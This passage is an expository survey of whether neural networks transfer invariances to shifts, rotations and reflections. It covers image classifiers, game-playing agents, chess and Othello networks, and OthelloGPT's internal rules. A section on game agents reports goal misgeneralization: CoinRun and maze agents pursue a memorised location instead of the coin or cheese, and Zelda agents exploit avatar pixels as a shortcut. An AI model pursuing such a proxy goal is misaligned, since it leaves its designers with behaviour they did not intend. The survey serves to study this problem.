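In the experiment with nine areas, VGG16's training images included letters in every part of the canvas, so unused pixels can't explain its failure to recognise letters moved to other areas. It had learned to recognise each letter only in a particular area, as expected of a rule tied to absolute coordinates. An oriented relative rule would still have worked after the letters moved.

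Biscione and Bowers conclude that a network needs to see all classes everywhere to become invariant to shifts. The last row of the table is the strongest evidence for this. When Z was restricted to one quadrant and the other 25 letters appeared everywhere, VGG16 still did not recognise Z outside that quadrant.

However, leaving out some examples also made location a clue to the letter. In training, Z appeared only in the upper-right quadrant, so a network could rule out Z elsewhere without making a training error. In the earlier two-stage experiments, all the new objects appeared in the same place, so location gave no clue to which object was present. This difference may partly explain why invariance carried over to new objects in those experiments but not to restricted letters that the network learned alongside the others.

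### Unseen combinations of object and view

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) obtained better results with partial coverage. They arranged their pictures in a square grid, with a row for each category and a column for each view, and trained networks to classify both. One grid had five car models seen from five ranges of angle between front and side, each 18° wide. Another had six kinds of toy vehicle photographed from six directions, and a third had nine digits in nine positions.

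Madan and colleagues held out one cell per row and column of each grid, which made five, six and nine combinations of category and view. The networks saw every category and every view in training, but never in these combinations. The researchers then varied how many of the remaining combinations the training set covered, while keeping the number of pictures fixed at 3,400 for the cars, 70,000 for the toy vehicles and 54,000 for the digits.

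Training on more combinations substantially improved accuracy on the held-out ones but slightly reduced it on familiar ones. In a control experiment, Madan and colleagues started with the views closest to the held-out ones and added increasingly distant views. Accuracy still rose, so the improvement did not come only from training on closer views.

When each car appears in more views, a network also gains less by relying on the view to identify the car. A view narrows the choice to two cars if each car appears in two of the five views, but only to four if each appears in four.

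Two separate networks, one for the category and one for the view, were much more accurate on held-out combinations than a single network that shared its convolutional layers between the tasks. This was true even when the separate networks had only an eighth as many neurons. Madan and colleagues suggest that a shared network has to preserve information about the view, which a network trained only to identify the category can discard.

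The experiments with digits and restricted letters both test familiar symbols at places where they never appeared in training, but the results differ, probably because of the networks' last layers. The ResNet-18 used by Madan and colleagues averages over all places at the end, and when they removed this step, its accuracy in naming digits at the held-out places fell to the baseline. The standard VGG16 lacks this step. A network therefore seems able to transfer shifts between objects if its architecture limits its use of place, but VGG16 did not learn to do so even from 25 fully covered letters.

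### Rotations in the plane and in depth

Averaging over places doesn't solve the problem of rotation. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021), Cooper, Harari and colleagues tested whether seeing other objects in every orientation could make up for this. Networks learned to tell apart 50 objects, which were aeroplanes, cars or figures built from cubes. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in all orientations and the rest only in a narrow range. In one version, the restricted objects turned all the way round one axis but stayed within about 6° and 14° of a fixed angle on the other two, a range that covers less than 1% of all orientations. Each object had 4,000 pictures, however many objects were restricted.

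The networks learned the training orientations almost perfectly. On restricted objects in new orientations, average accuracy rose with the number of fully seen objects, but very unevenly across orientations. Accuracy was well above chance for the orientations that Cooper and colleagues classed as generalisable, which were mostly views that looked like a familiar view rotated in the picture plane. For the other orientations, average accuracy was at or below chance, which is 2% with 50 objects.

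They described this pattern with a simple model. Any rotation between two orientations is equivalent to a single turn through an angle φ about an axis e. If c is the direction of the camera, the turn lies in the picture plane when e is parallel to c. The model gives each new orientation θ two scores:

A(θ) = max |1 − φ/π|

E(θ) = max |c · e|

The maximum is over all the orientations in which the restricted objects appeared during training. A is close to 1 if one of these orientations is only a small rotation away from θ, and E is 1 if rotating one of them within the picture plane gives θ. Two more scores use the same comparisons for views with matching silhouettes, such as an aeroplane seen from the front and from behind.

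The four scores combined had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the measured accuracies in all the main experiments. Cooper and colleagues fitted the model to these same accuracies, so the correlation measures how well the model describes them rather than how well it predicts new results. The score for in-plane turns became a better predictor as the number of fully seen objects increased, which suggests that the extra objects mainly helped with this kind of rotation.

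The same pattern appeared in three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a network pretrained on ImageNet, and when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the restricted ones were cube figures. Cooper and colleagues argue that neurons learn from the fully seen objects to detect a feature in many orientations, and then respond to the same feature in the restricted objects.

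The below-chance results may have the same cause as the failures on restricted letters. In training, only the fully seen aeroplanes appeared outside the narrow range of orientations. A network that learned to choose only among them at those orientations would score below chance on the restricted aeroplanes.

The same clue was available for in-plane turns, so it doesn't explain why they were easier. A more likely reason is that an in-plane turn rearranges the visible parts in the same way for every object, while a turn in depth hides some surfaces and reveals others. Cooper and colleagues suspect that these hidden surfaces are the main obstacle. Knowing what 40 aeroplanes look like from below isn't enough to work out the underside of another seen only from the front.

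Architecture may help networks handle rotation in depth. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of the model converts a picture of a cube figure into a three-dimensional representation that a program can rotate to draw the figure from another angle. This stage needed 50,000 pairs of training pictures of such figures, so its success with these figures does not show that it could infer the hidden side of an unfamiliar kind of object.

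### Classes with few examples

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found poor transfer even for rotations within the picture plane. They trained networks on 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters and turned each training picture once, by a random angle. The training set had 7,864 pictures, with 4,828 in the largest class and only five in the smallest. The test was how much the network's estimated label probabilities changed when a new picture was turned. For a network P, a picture x and a turned copy x′, the measure is the average of

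D(P(·|x) ‖ P(·|x′))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if turning the picture changes none of the probabilities.

The probabilities changed more for smaller classes. Showing the small classes more often later in training reduced the difference but didn't remove it, because repeating the same few pictures adds no new orientations. In another test, every class had the same number of original pictures, but the larger classes had more rotated copies of them. The trend was the same, so it came largely from the variety of orientations rather than the number of different handwritten characters.

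Zhou and colleagues had more success when they trained a separate network to perform the transformation. This network learned to produce altered versions of a picture without using its class label, and they used the altered pictures as extra training examples for the small classes. The network learned to change background brightness and stroke thickness, even for characters from the smallest class. They did not try this with rotation because they knew of no similar network that had learned to rotate pictures.

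### Why some experiments found transfer and others did not

Cooper and colleagues found partial transfer of in-plane rotations, while Zhou and colleagues found little. The number of objects seen in many orientations could explain much of this difference. The class sizes that Zhou and colleagues used fall steeply. The second-largest class has about 1,200 pictures, and only six of the 49 classes have more than 100. In Cooper and colleagues' experiments, at least 10 of the 50 objects appeared in all orientations, and transfer was stronger when 40 did.

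This explanation fits Perin and Deny's networks less well, because they did badly even though only one digit had a missing orientation. The wide spacing between their angles may have mattered more. Cooper and colleagues used thousands of pictures of each object, which covered its orientations much more densely.

The studies also set different standards for success. Cooper and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold for calling an orientation generalisable, to include cases where a network did only slightly better than chance. With 50 objects, chance is 2%, so a network with 10% accuracy would score five times the chance level but still be wrong nine times in ten. "Partial transfer" in one study and "poor transfer" in another may therefore describe networks that perform more similarly than the terms suggest.

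The choice between a convolutional network and a transformer doesn't seem to explain the disagreement over rotation, because Cooper and colleagues found the same pattern in both. The last layers might still matter, as they did for shifts. Biscione and Bowers tested restricted letters only on VGG16, which Cooper and colleagues did not include, so we can't tell whether its fully connected layers would also block the transfer of rotations.

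### From small experiments to large models

These experiments mostly used small networks and simple pictures, and the networks learned from labels. Self-supervised models such as DINOv2 train without labels, so their training can't reward linking a label to a place or an orientation, as training could in the experiments with restricted letters and aeroplanes. These models may still learn other links, such as those between an object and its usual background, but results from labelled training can't show how strong those links would be.

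Scale might change the results too. A training set of billions of pictures probably shows far more than 40 objects from many sides. If in-plane transfer keeps growing with the number of such objects, a model trained on that set could recognise a new object in orientations in which that object never appeared during training. But an increase between 10 and 40 objects is weak evidence of what would happen with thousands. For most turns in depth, accuracy stayed at or below chance even with 40.

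Many already trained recognisers fail on some poses, which is consistent with this lack of transfer in depth. Gemini 1.5 is the exception, and it may have transferred better or just seen a wider range of poses in training. Testing which explanation is right would require training a model of similar size on data that deliberately omits some poses of some objects.

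## Training experiments with game-playing agents

Researchers have also trained agents, which are programs that choose one action after another. Most learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a network tries out actions and adjusts its weights to collect more reward. When there were only a few training levels, building in rotation or changing the agent's view often helped a lot. Some agents failed instead because they had learned to go to the place where the reward had always been.

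### Rotated mazes

Deac and colleagues trained agents on two games in which the player moves through a maze seen from above. They used five mazes of 14×14 squares for MiniPacman and 500 mazes of 64×64 for Chaser. Each agent then played the same mazes from random starting positions, the same mazes turned by 90°, 180° or 270°, and new mazes that were not rotations of the old ones.

The baseline was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its game and plans with it. Its encoder turns the map into a *latent state*, a set of arrays of numbers. A transition network predicts how an action changes this state, and other networks estimate the reward, the value of the state and the most promising actions. A tree search then uses these predictions to choose a move.

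In Equivariant MuZero, the latent state has four parts of equal size. Let X be the map, R a clockwise quarter-turn and h a convolutional network. Leaving out the action, which the encoder treats in the same way, the latent state is

E(X) = (h(X), h(RX), h(R²X), h(R³X))

If the map turns, the encoder produces

E(RX) = (h(RX), h(R²X), h(R³X), h(X))

These are the same four arrays, each moved up one place, with the first now last. Rotating the map therefore only reorders the latent state, and the later networks preserve this. In MiniPacman, the transition network applies one function to each part separately. The reward and value networks add up the four parts, so the order makes no difference. The policy network, which rates the moves, combines them as

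P(a) = ¼ [π(a | z₁) + π(Ra | z₂) + π(R²a | z₃) + π(R³a | z₄)]

where z₁ to z₄ are the parts, a is a move and Ra is the same move turned by 90°. When the parts move up one place, the probability of a passes to Ra, as it should.

The search could favour one direction even if the networks don't, so Deac and colleagues prove separately, by induction, that it is equivariant. All visit counts and value estimates start at zero, so they correspond on the original and turned maps. If they correspond after some number of updates, the search chooses corresponding moves next, and the updated numbers correspond too. The only exception is a tie between two moves, which Deac and colleagues propose to break at random. A similar detail, Stockfish's arbitrary move order, caused many of its inconsistencies on reflected boards.

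On MiniPacman, Equivariant MuZero earned the same average reward on the rotated mazes as on the originals. This follows from the proof, so the result mainly confirms that the program worked as intended. The new mazes are a better test of what the agent learned, and it generally did well on those too. Standard MuZero did much worse on both the rotated and the new mazes.

Deac and colleagues then replaced one component at a time with an ordinary version. An ordinary policy network made no significant difference. An ordinary encoder lowered the agent's performance to that of standard MuZero, even though the transition network still had its four-part structure. That structure helped only when the encoder filled the four parts with corresponding descriptions of the map.

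Standard MuZero failed on new mazes as well as rotated ones, even though the new mazes had no unusual orientation. Its failure on the rotated mazes therefore can't be explained only by it having learned rules that worked in one orientation. At least part of the problem was that five mazes are too few to learn from. The differences between the agents shrank when all of them trained on at least 20 times as many maps. A hundred mazes contain many corridors and corners facing each way, and standard MuZero probably learned from this variety some of what was built into Equivariant MuZero. The paper gives no scores for the larger training sets, so we don't know whether the gap closed completely.

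Equivariant MuZero also did better on Chaser, even with 500 training mazes. But Chaser has larger mazes and a more complicated set of actions, so comparing the two games doesn't show how many mazes are enough. The Chaser agent used an ordinary policy network because of those actions, so the proof of equivariance doesn't cover the whole agent.

### Changing what the agent sees

Canonicalisation would be simpler than redesigning every network, but Deac and colleagues suggest that MiniPacman may have no suitable standard frame. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) based the frame on the agent's avatar, its figure in the game.

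Ye and colleagues changed the picture in three ways. Centring shifts the picture to keep the avatar in the middle. Rotation turns the picture so that the avatar always faces up, and the program turns the chosen action back before carrying it out. Cropping shows only the avatar's surroundings and requires centring. They trained three agents for each possible combination on four simple arcade games. In Zelda, the player fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding enemies. Simple Zelda has no enemies or walls. In Boulder Dash and Solarfox, the player collects diamonds. Simple Zelda had 1,190 training levels, and the other games had five each. The table shows the percentage of games won on new levels.

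| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulder Dash | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.0 |
| Rotated | 70.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 86.1 |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 90.7 |
| Centred, cropped and rotated | 62.9 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 86.4 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that an agent with a narrow view that always faces forward can beat up to 90% of new levels after training on five. The 90% figure comes from agents playing Solarfox with a view that did not rotate. Agents with rotation added won 86.4%, a difference within the variation between the three agents. Centring alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the original view. Agents with rotation alone won only 29.5% of games even on their training levels.

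In Zelda, rotation raised the score of the centred and cropped agents from 5.2% to 22.0%. Both groups won about two-thirds of games on their training levels, so most of what they had learned still didn't transfer. In Boulder Dash, no group won more than 30% of games even in training, so the near-zero scores on new levels are weak evidence about generalisation.

Centring may have helped because the network's three convolutional layers were followed by a fully connected layer, which had separate weights for each place in the picture. Such a network may have to learn what to do about an enemy to the right of the avatar separately for every place where the avatar can stand. If the avatar is always in the middle, an enemy to its right always appears at the same place in the picture, so a rule about fixed places also works as a rule about positions relative to the avatar.

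Game-playing agents can sometimes learn transferable behaviour from a fixed view of the whole level. Ye and colleagues' agents won 49% of new Solarfox levels with the original view, and Equivariant MuZero transferred to new mazes with a view of the whole map from above. Ye and colleagues' claim that deep reinforcement learning does not, in general, learn such behaviour from a fixed view is therefore too strong.

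A centred view can also help with generalisation that isn't spatial. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) studied *systematic generalisation*, the ability to combine familiar words or actions in new ways. An agent given written instructions learned to lift ten objects but to put only three of them on a bed. It was then tested on putting the other seven on the bed.

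In a 9×9 grid seen from above, the agent succeeded in 40% of the tests. When the view followed the agent and showed only the 5×5 area around it, the agent succeeded in 60%. In a three-dimensional room with a first-person view, it succeeded in 63%. Most of the three-dimensional room's advantage therefore seems to come from the frame of reference rather than the third dimension.

The smaller view also hid part of the room, which might have helped by forcing the agent to remember what it had seen. Hill and colleagues tested this with a centred view large enough to always show the whole room. The agent succeeded in 64% of the tests, so the benefit did not come from hiding part of the room. They think the centred view helped mainly because the agent always appeared at the same place in it. In the fixed view, the agent had to recognise itself at any of 81 places, often while hidden under an object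 it had never carried to the bed. They trained only five agents in each condition, and results varied a lot between agents, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Seeing objects from many sides also helped. In a task with new combinations of colour and shape, a network trained on single still pictures chose the right object 80% of the time. An agent that had nearly the same network but could walk around and look at the objects was right every time. Hill and colleagues compare this to data augmentation, with the agent's own movement supplying the extra views.

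### Learning a place instead of an object

An agent can win every training level of Simple Zelda without learning to look for the key and the door. The avatar started in the middle of each level, with the key and the door to its left in all the training levels and to its right in the test levels. With the original view, the agents won 100% of games in training and none in the test. When Ye and colleagues watched recordings from preliminary experiments, they found that the agent had simply memorised that it should go left.

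Centring the picture on the avatar hardly helped, because the key was still always to its left. Rotating the picture to match the direction the avatar faced helped much more. The avatar started each game facing a random direction, so rotation put the key above, below, left or right of it in different games, and the agent could no longer win every training game by going in one fixed direction on the screen.

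Even then, the agents at first found another shortcut. The avatar's image turned with the rest of the picture, and the agents used its pixels to work out which way the level had originally faced. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues replaced the avatar with a plain square in all the experiments in the table.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe similar failures in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. Another agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still tended to go to that corner. Both agents could still jump over obstacles or navigate a maze, but they used these skills to reach the wrong place.

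This kind of shortcut is different from a missing symmetry. A symmetry of the task transforms the whole input, so the coin and the level keep their relation to each other. Moving only the coin changes that relation, and an agent with every symmetry of the game built in could still ignore the coin's position. Suppose that in training, a rotation-equivariant maze agent always starts at the bottom left and finds the cheese at the top right. It could learn to go to the corner opposite its start, which would work in every rotated copy of the training mazes but fail if the cheese moved to a different corner and the start stayed the same.

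The remedies differ for the same reason. To prevent the CoinRun failure, the experimenter has to vary where the coin lies. Langosco and colleagues found that doing this in even a small share of the training levels helped a great deal. Rotated or mirrored copies of whole levels would still have had the coin at the end. In Simple Zelda, mirrored copies should have worked, because reflecting a level with the key and door on the left gives one with both on the right.

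These tests also don't show that the agents were unable to recognise a key or a coin in a new place. An agent might recognise the coin and still not go to it, because going to the end of the level earned the full reward throughout training. Similarly, the image networks that learned each letter in only one part of the canvas could have used location as a clue to the letter.

### Augmentation in Go and Othello

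AlphaZero trained without the rotated and reflected boards that AlphaGo Zero used, but it still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero. This augmentation is therefore not necessary for superhuman play. The two programs also differed in other ways, so their match doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2017), in *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks to predict the next move in 6.9 million positions from tournament games. Some networks were trained on the positions as recorded, and others were also trained on the seven rotated and reflected copies of each position. The networks learned only from these records, without rewards. The table shows how often the networks predicted the human player's move and what share of the available points they won against 13 earlier Othello programs.

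| Convolutional layers | Moves predicted, as recorded | Moves predicted, with copies | Points won, as recorded | Points won, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.1% | 56.9% | 77.9% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 58.7% | 84.6% | 89.0% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 60.1% | 85.4% | 91.8% |

All the networks predicted moves on the same unrotated test positions. The copies therefore improved play even on unrotated boards, probably because they gave the network more examples of each pattern. The experiment did not test whether networks trained without copies failed on rotated boards.

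Some of the gain may not come from symmetry. The networks given copies were also trained on about 2.5 times as many batches of examples, and on 95% of their data instead of 75%. Liskowski and colleagues split each dataset separately into training and test positions, so some of the test positions may have been in the larger training set. Any overlap probably inflated the accuracy only slightly, because the networks' accuracy on training and test positions differed by only about one percentage point. Overlap also can't explain the better results in actual games.

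Liskowski and colleagues were surprised that convolutional networks did so well, because shifting a pattern in Othello can change its meaning. They suggest that some patterns must be translation-invariant to some extent. The capture rule is one such pattern, and the networks learned it almost perfectly. The larger networks' top-ranked move was legal in 99.99% of positions, although they were not given the legal moves. The fully connected layers at the end could supply the knowledge of corners and edges that good moves also require.

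### Mirrored patterns in checkers

Carroll tested built-in symmetry on checkers (draughts), using almost a million positions from 22,000 tournament games. The program first turned every board so that the player to move was playing upwards, which left only the left–right reflection to build into the network. Networks with this reflection built in (equivariant networks) predicted the next move more accurately than ordinary networks with a similar number of weights. This held at every size tested, from networks too small to fit the data to ones that clearly overfitted it. The equivariant networks overfitted only marginally less, as measured by the gap between accuracy on training and test positions.

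The benefit of the reflection is harder to explain. Checkers uses only the 32 dark squares, and reflecting an 8×8 board from left to right moves every dark square onto a light one. The mirror image of a real position can therefore never occur in a game, so guaranteeing that the network treats the two alike does not by itself improve its play.

Mirror images of local patterns occur in checkers, even though reflection isn't strictly a symmetry of the board. If we reflect a group of pieces and shift it by one column, the pieces are back on dark squares, and a jump to the upper left has become a jump to the upper right. Carroll used purely convolutional networks, which already share their weights across shifts. Adding the reflection let the networks apply what they learned about a jump in one direction to its mirror image. The benefit probably came from sharing relative rules between mirrored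 patterns.

### Position in chess transformers

Designers of chess transformers must choose how to encode each square's position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) compares several schemes, and *Chessformer* (2026) defines the two simplest.

With *absolute position embeddings*, each square has its own embedding, so the network has to learn that a1 to b3 and d4 to e6 are the same knight move.

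With *relative biases*, the network adds a learned number to the attention between two squares that depends only on the difference in column and the difference in row. Each difference can range from −7 to 7, so every attention head (one of several units that compute attention in parallel) needs 15 × 15 = 225 numbers for the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. The two knight moves now share one number. A knight move in another direction has a different number, so the scheme favours rules that depend on both relative position and direction. If the number also had to stay the same under all eight symmetries of the board, each head would need only 36, but it could not use them to tell forwards from backwards, as it must for pawns.

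Neither scheme accounts for the pieces between two squares. A rook on a1 attacks a8 if the column is empty, but not if a pawn stands on a2. Many position schemes for language also weaken attention with distance, according to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, but a bishop can attack a square at the other end of the board.

Leela Chess Zero's newer networks handle this with a more flexible scheme called *Geometric Attention Bias*. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes how the network compresses the whole board into a short summary, then uses that summary to generate a new bias for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares in every head. The connection between a1 and a8 can therefore be strong in one position and weak in another. Another Leela network, described in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), receives a 64 × 64 table of how pieces can move between squares as part of its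 input, so it doesn't have to learn these relations from examples.

Relative biases are the same for every pair of squares with the same displacement, whatever the training data. Geometric Attention Bias is more flexible and can produce different biases for two such pairs, or for a board and its rotated copy, so any symmetry between them has to be learned in training. This suits chess, where a square's location on the board often matters, but the design doesn't guarantee that Leela will pass the tests on rotated pawnless boards.

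### Rotated cameras

When the camera turns but the robot stays as it was, the robot's joints still need the same commands, so a controller that works from images should be invariant to the camera's rotation. In the maze games, by contrast, the correct action rotated with the map.

In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) used camera pictures to train simulated robots to walk, balance a pole, open doors and do other tasks. Their method builds on an agent that, like MuZero, plans with a learned model. An unfamiliar background can distort the agent's latent state, and each further step of planning may increase the error. During training, the method shifts the pictures slightly and blends other images into some of them. The model learns to predict the same future states from the blended pictures as from those that were only shifted.

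The robots trained on clean scenes and then faced changes such as new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. VIGOR outscored eight other methods, averaging 778 against 752 for the next best on one set of tasks, and 132 against 92 on another. When the camera was rotated, however, all the methods did much worse, and none could control the robots reliably. In one version of this test, the camera started each episode at a random angle, up to 27° from its usual direction about each axis in the easy setting and up to 72° in the hard one. In the other, it also kept moving during the episode.

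None of the methods had been trained on rotated views, so this result fits the pattern found with image networks, which were mostly robust to the kinds of change covered in their training. Like rotations in depth, these camera turns hide some parts of the robot and foreshorten others, so rotating the training images within their own plane would not cover them.

The tests don't isolate rotation, though, because they also changed the distance between the camera and the robot. In some episodes the robot left the picture altogether, and no controller could have responded to it then, whatever rules it had learned. A fairer test would keep the robot in view at a fixed distance and turn the camera about one axis at a time.

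## What is found inside the networks

A network with one shared rule and a network with a separate rule for every place and direction can give the same answers on every transformation test. To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside the network. They have done this most thoroughly for OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. Many of its neurons follow rules about particular squares. The chess networks of Leela Chess Zero seem to rely more on relations between squares, partly because they receive the board in a different form.

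A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its input. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them. A *neuron* is a unit within a layer that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. If the sum is high enough, the neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the vector.

A *linear probe* tests what information a vector contains. For a board square s and a vector h, the probe computes

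W_s h

where W_s is a small table of weights that the experimenter trains. The result is three scores, one for each possible state of the square, and the probe picks the highest. An accurate probe shows that the information is in the vector, but not that the network uses it. *Ablation* tests whether it does: the experimenter replaces a neuron's output with zero, or with its average, and sees how the network's predictions change.

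### OthelloGPT's internal board

OthelloGPT has 25 million weights in eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-examines earlier probing results, found that the network predicted a legal move in 99.94% of 58,992 positions. The figure fell to 98.67% after a forced pass, which the list of moves does not record.

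The first probes classified squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes of this kind had error rates above 20%, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). Later researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, so the label for a black disc changes from one move to the next. With these labels, linear probes exceeded 99% accuracy from the end of layer 4 onwards.

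This coding represents colour relative to the player and position in absolute terms. It lets the network use one rule for both players, but "D3 is mine" still refers to a fixed square, and each of the 64 squares has its own probe.

A probe could also do fairly well even if the network had not worked out any captures, because many discs keep their original colour. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares the probes with simple summaries of the moves. The fullest summary records who played on each square and how long ago, which gives the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. By this comparison, the case for OthelloGPT having an internal board is strongest for the "mine" and "yours" coding.

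The network also uses this board. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited the network's vectors to change the state of one or more squares, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was close to zero. Singh and colleagues found no second linear copy of the board at the end of layer 5. When they removed the directions the probes relied on and trained new probes, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three possible states.

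### Rules about particular squares

To track the board, OthelloGPT has to compute which squares are occupied and who owns each disc. Occupancy is fairly easy to compute, because a square stays occupied once a disc is played there. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, some attention heads in layer 0 pass this information to later moves.

Ownership is harder because discs change colour. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one rule in detail. The note names rows with the letters A to H and columns with the numbers 0 to 7, so B4, C4 and D4 lie directly below A4. The rule is:

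If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, update B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

This is a rough version of a capture down the column. The player who took A4 is now the opponent, so any discs trapped below it are the opponent's. But the rule doesn't depend on what colour the discs were or on whether another disc closes the line at the far end.

Neuron 421 in layer 1 carries out this rule. At the sixth move of one game, the probe did not clearly classify C4 after layer 0 but correctly classified it as "theirs" after layer 1. The neuron contributed about 37% of this change, and about 60% of its activation came from the signal that A4 had just been played. The signal therefore explains 20% to 25% of the change. Two other neurons in the layer also pushed squares below A4 towards "theirs".

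The note examines 50 games. In 13 of them, B4 or C4 did not become "theirs" after the move at A4. In six of the 13, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron did not fire. In the other seven, B4 or C4 was "mine" but the neuron fired anyway. Later layers corrected these mistakes by layer 4.

The note also explains how an empty B4 suppresses neuron 421. When A4 is played before B4, a neuron in layer 0 fires and suppresses it. The layer 0 neuron gets its information from three attention heads, which respond to B4 if it appears earlier in the list of moves. The mechanism is tied to absolute coordinates, since it depends on the tokens for particular squares and would not work for the same discs one column to the right.

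The note belongs to a wider 2024 project that also studied how OthelloGPT turns its internal board into legal moves. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect patterns that make one particular move legal. For example, a neuron might fire when any of several lines of discs makes G1 legal. Each neuron had an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 board positions. This score is 1 only if the neuron fires whenever one of its patterns is present and at no other time.

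The researchers kept only neurons whose patterns all allow the same move, so each of the 610 corresponds to one square because of how they were chosen. This doesn't rule out neurons that correspond to several squares. The chosen neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 alone detect 75.2% of all possible patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the researchers included neurons that correspond to more than one move and lowered the required score to 0.9.

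Ablation confirmed that these neurons affect the predictions, although the effects were small in most layers. Silencing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5%. Silencing one in layer 7 raised the probability by an average of 15%, so the neurons there suppress legal moves. The researchers suggest that this suppression helps the network give all legal moves equal probability, as its training on random moves requires.

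### Describing neurons with decision trees

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from a sequence of up to four yes-or-no tests. Each test concerns the state of a square, the latest move or the discs that move captured. For instance, a tree might check whether C0 is empty and then whether D1 is "theirs".

In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Some of the others may follow rules that are too long for these trees. A line with n enemy discs involves n + 2 squares, including the empty square and the player's own disc at the far end, so a tree limited to four questions can fully describe only lines with one or two enemy discs.

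Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-described neurons with the trees that described them, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Accuracy dropped sharply when they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activation.

Another experiment tested whether the neurons respond to lines in a particular direction. For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They silenced the neurons that matched one pattern, then measured the effect on positions containing only that pattern and on positions containing only the other.

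| Effect on the move's probability | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The last two rows give the percentage of cases, and the 48 outer squares are those outside the central 4×4 area. Singh and colleagues describe the effect as roughly five to ten times stronger for the matching pattern. That ratio fits the severe drops on the outer squares better than the average drop, which was less than twice as large for the matching pattern. In about 71% of the matching cases, the probability stayed above a tenth of its original value, so other parts of the network must support the same predictions.

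The experiment suggests that OthelloGPT has partly separate neurons for different directions, even when the legal move is on the same square. If it had used a single rule for each square regardless of direction, it would have lost both patterns equally.

### Colours copied from earlier moves

Rules in individual neurons don't seem to explain how OthelloGPT keeps track of captured discs. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tried to explain captures with neurons that each recognise a line in a fixed direction ending at a fixed square. One neuron in layer 1 fitted this well, and appeared to respond when a disc placed on H7, G6 or F5 captured a diagonal line running up to C2.

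Maar matched neurons to such rules using 10,000 games. For each move, he then kept active only the neurons in a layer that matched the rules for that move, and fixed the rest at their average activation. If the theory were right, the active neurons should have been enough to mark the captured discs. In most layers, they did no better than having no active neurons. They did better only in later layers, where many neurons matched the rules and so remained active.

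He instead proposes that the attention heads largely determine each disc's colour by copying it from earlier moves, giving more weight to moves at which the disc changed colour and less to distant moves. A calculation based on this idea agreed with the real attention layers on 81.8% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. Different heads do this for different regions of the board.

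Singh and colleagues cite this work as identifying "flip" circuits that are not rule-based. Maar himself is more cautious, calling his result mild evidence against the theory that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He notes that he tested only one kind of rule and that his code may have contained a bug.

### How many rules sharing could save

We can count the rules OthelloGPT would need if it shared them between places or directions. A pattern that makes a move legal has an empty square at one end, the player's own disc at the other, and enemy discs on every square between them. The two ends can be 2 to 7 squares apart.

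A row of eight squares has 8 − d places for such a pattern in each direction, or 21 over all six lengths. With two directions and 16 rows and columns, that makes 672 patterns. Each of the four diagonal directions has (8 − d)² places for a given length, or 91 over all lengths, which adds 364 patterns. The total is 1,036.

The table uses all 1,036 patterns, including 76 whose empty square would be one of the four in the centre. Those squares are occupied from the start, so only 960 patterns can ever make a move legal.

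| What the network shares | Separate rules needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,036 |
| Rotations and reflections | 140 |
| Shifts | 48 |
| Shifts, rotations and reflections | 12 |

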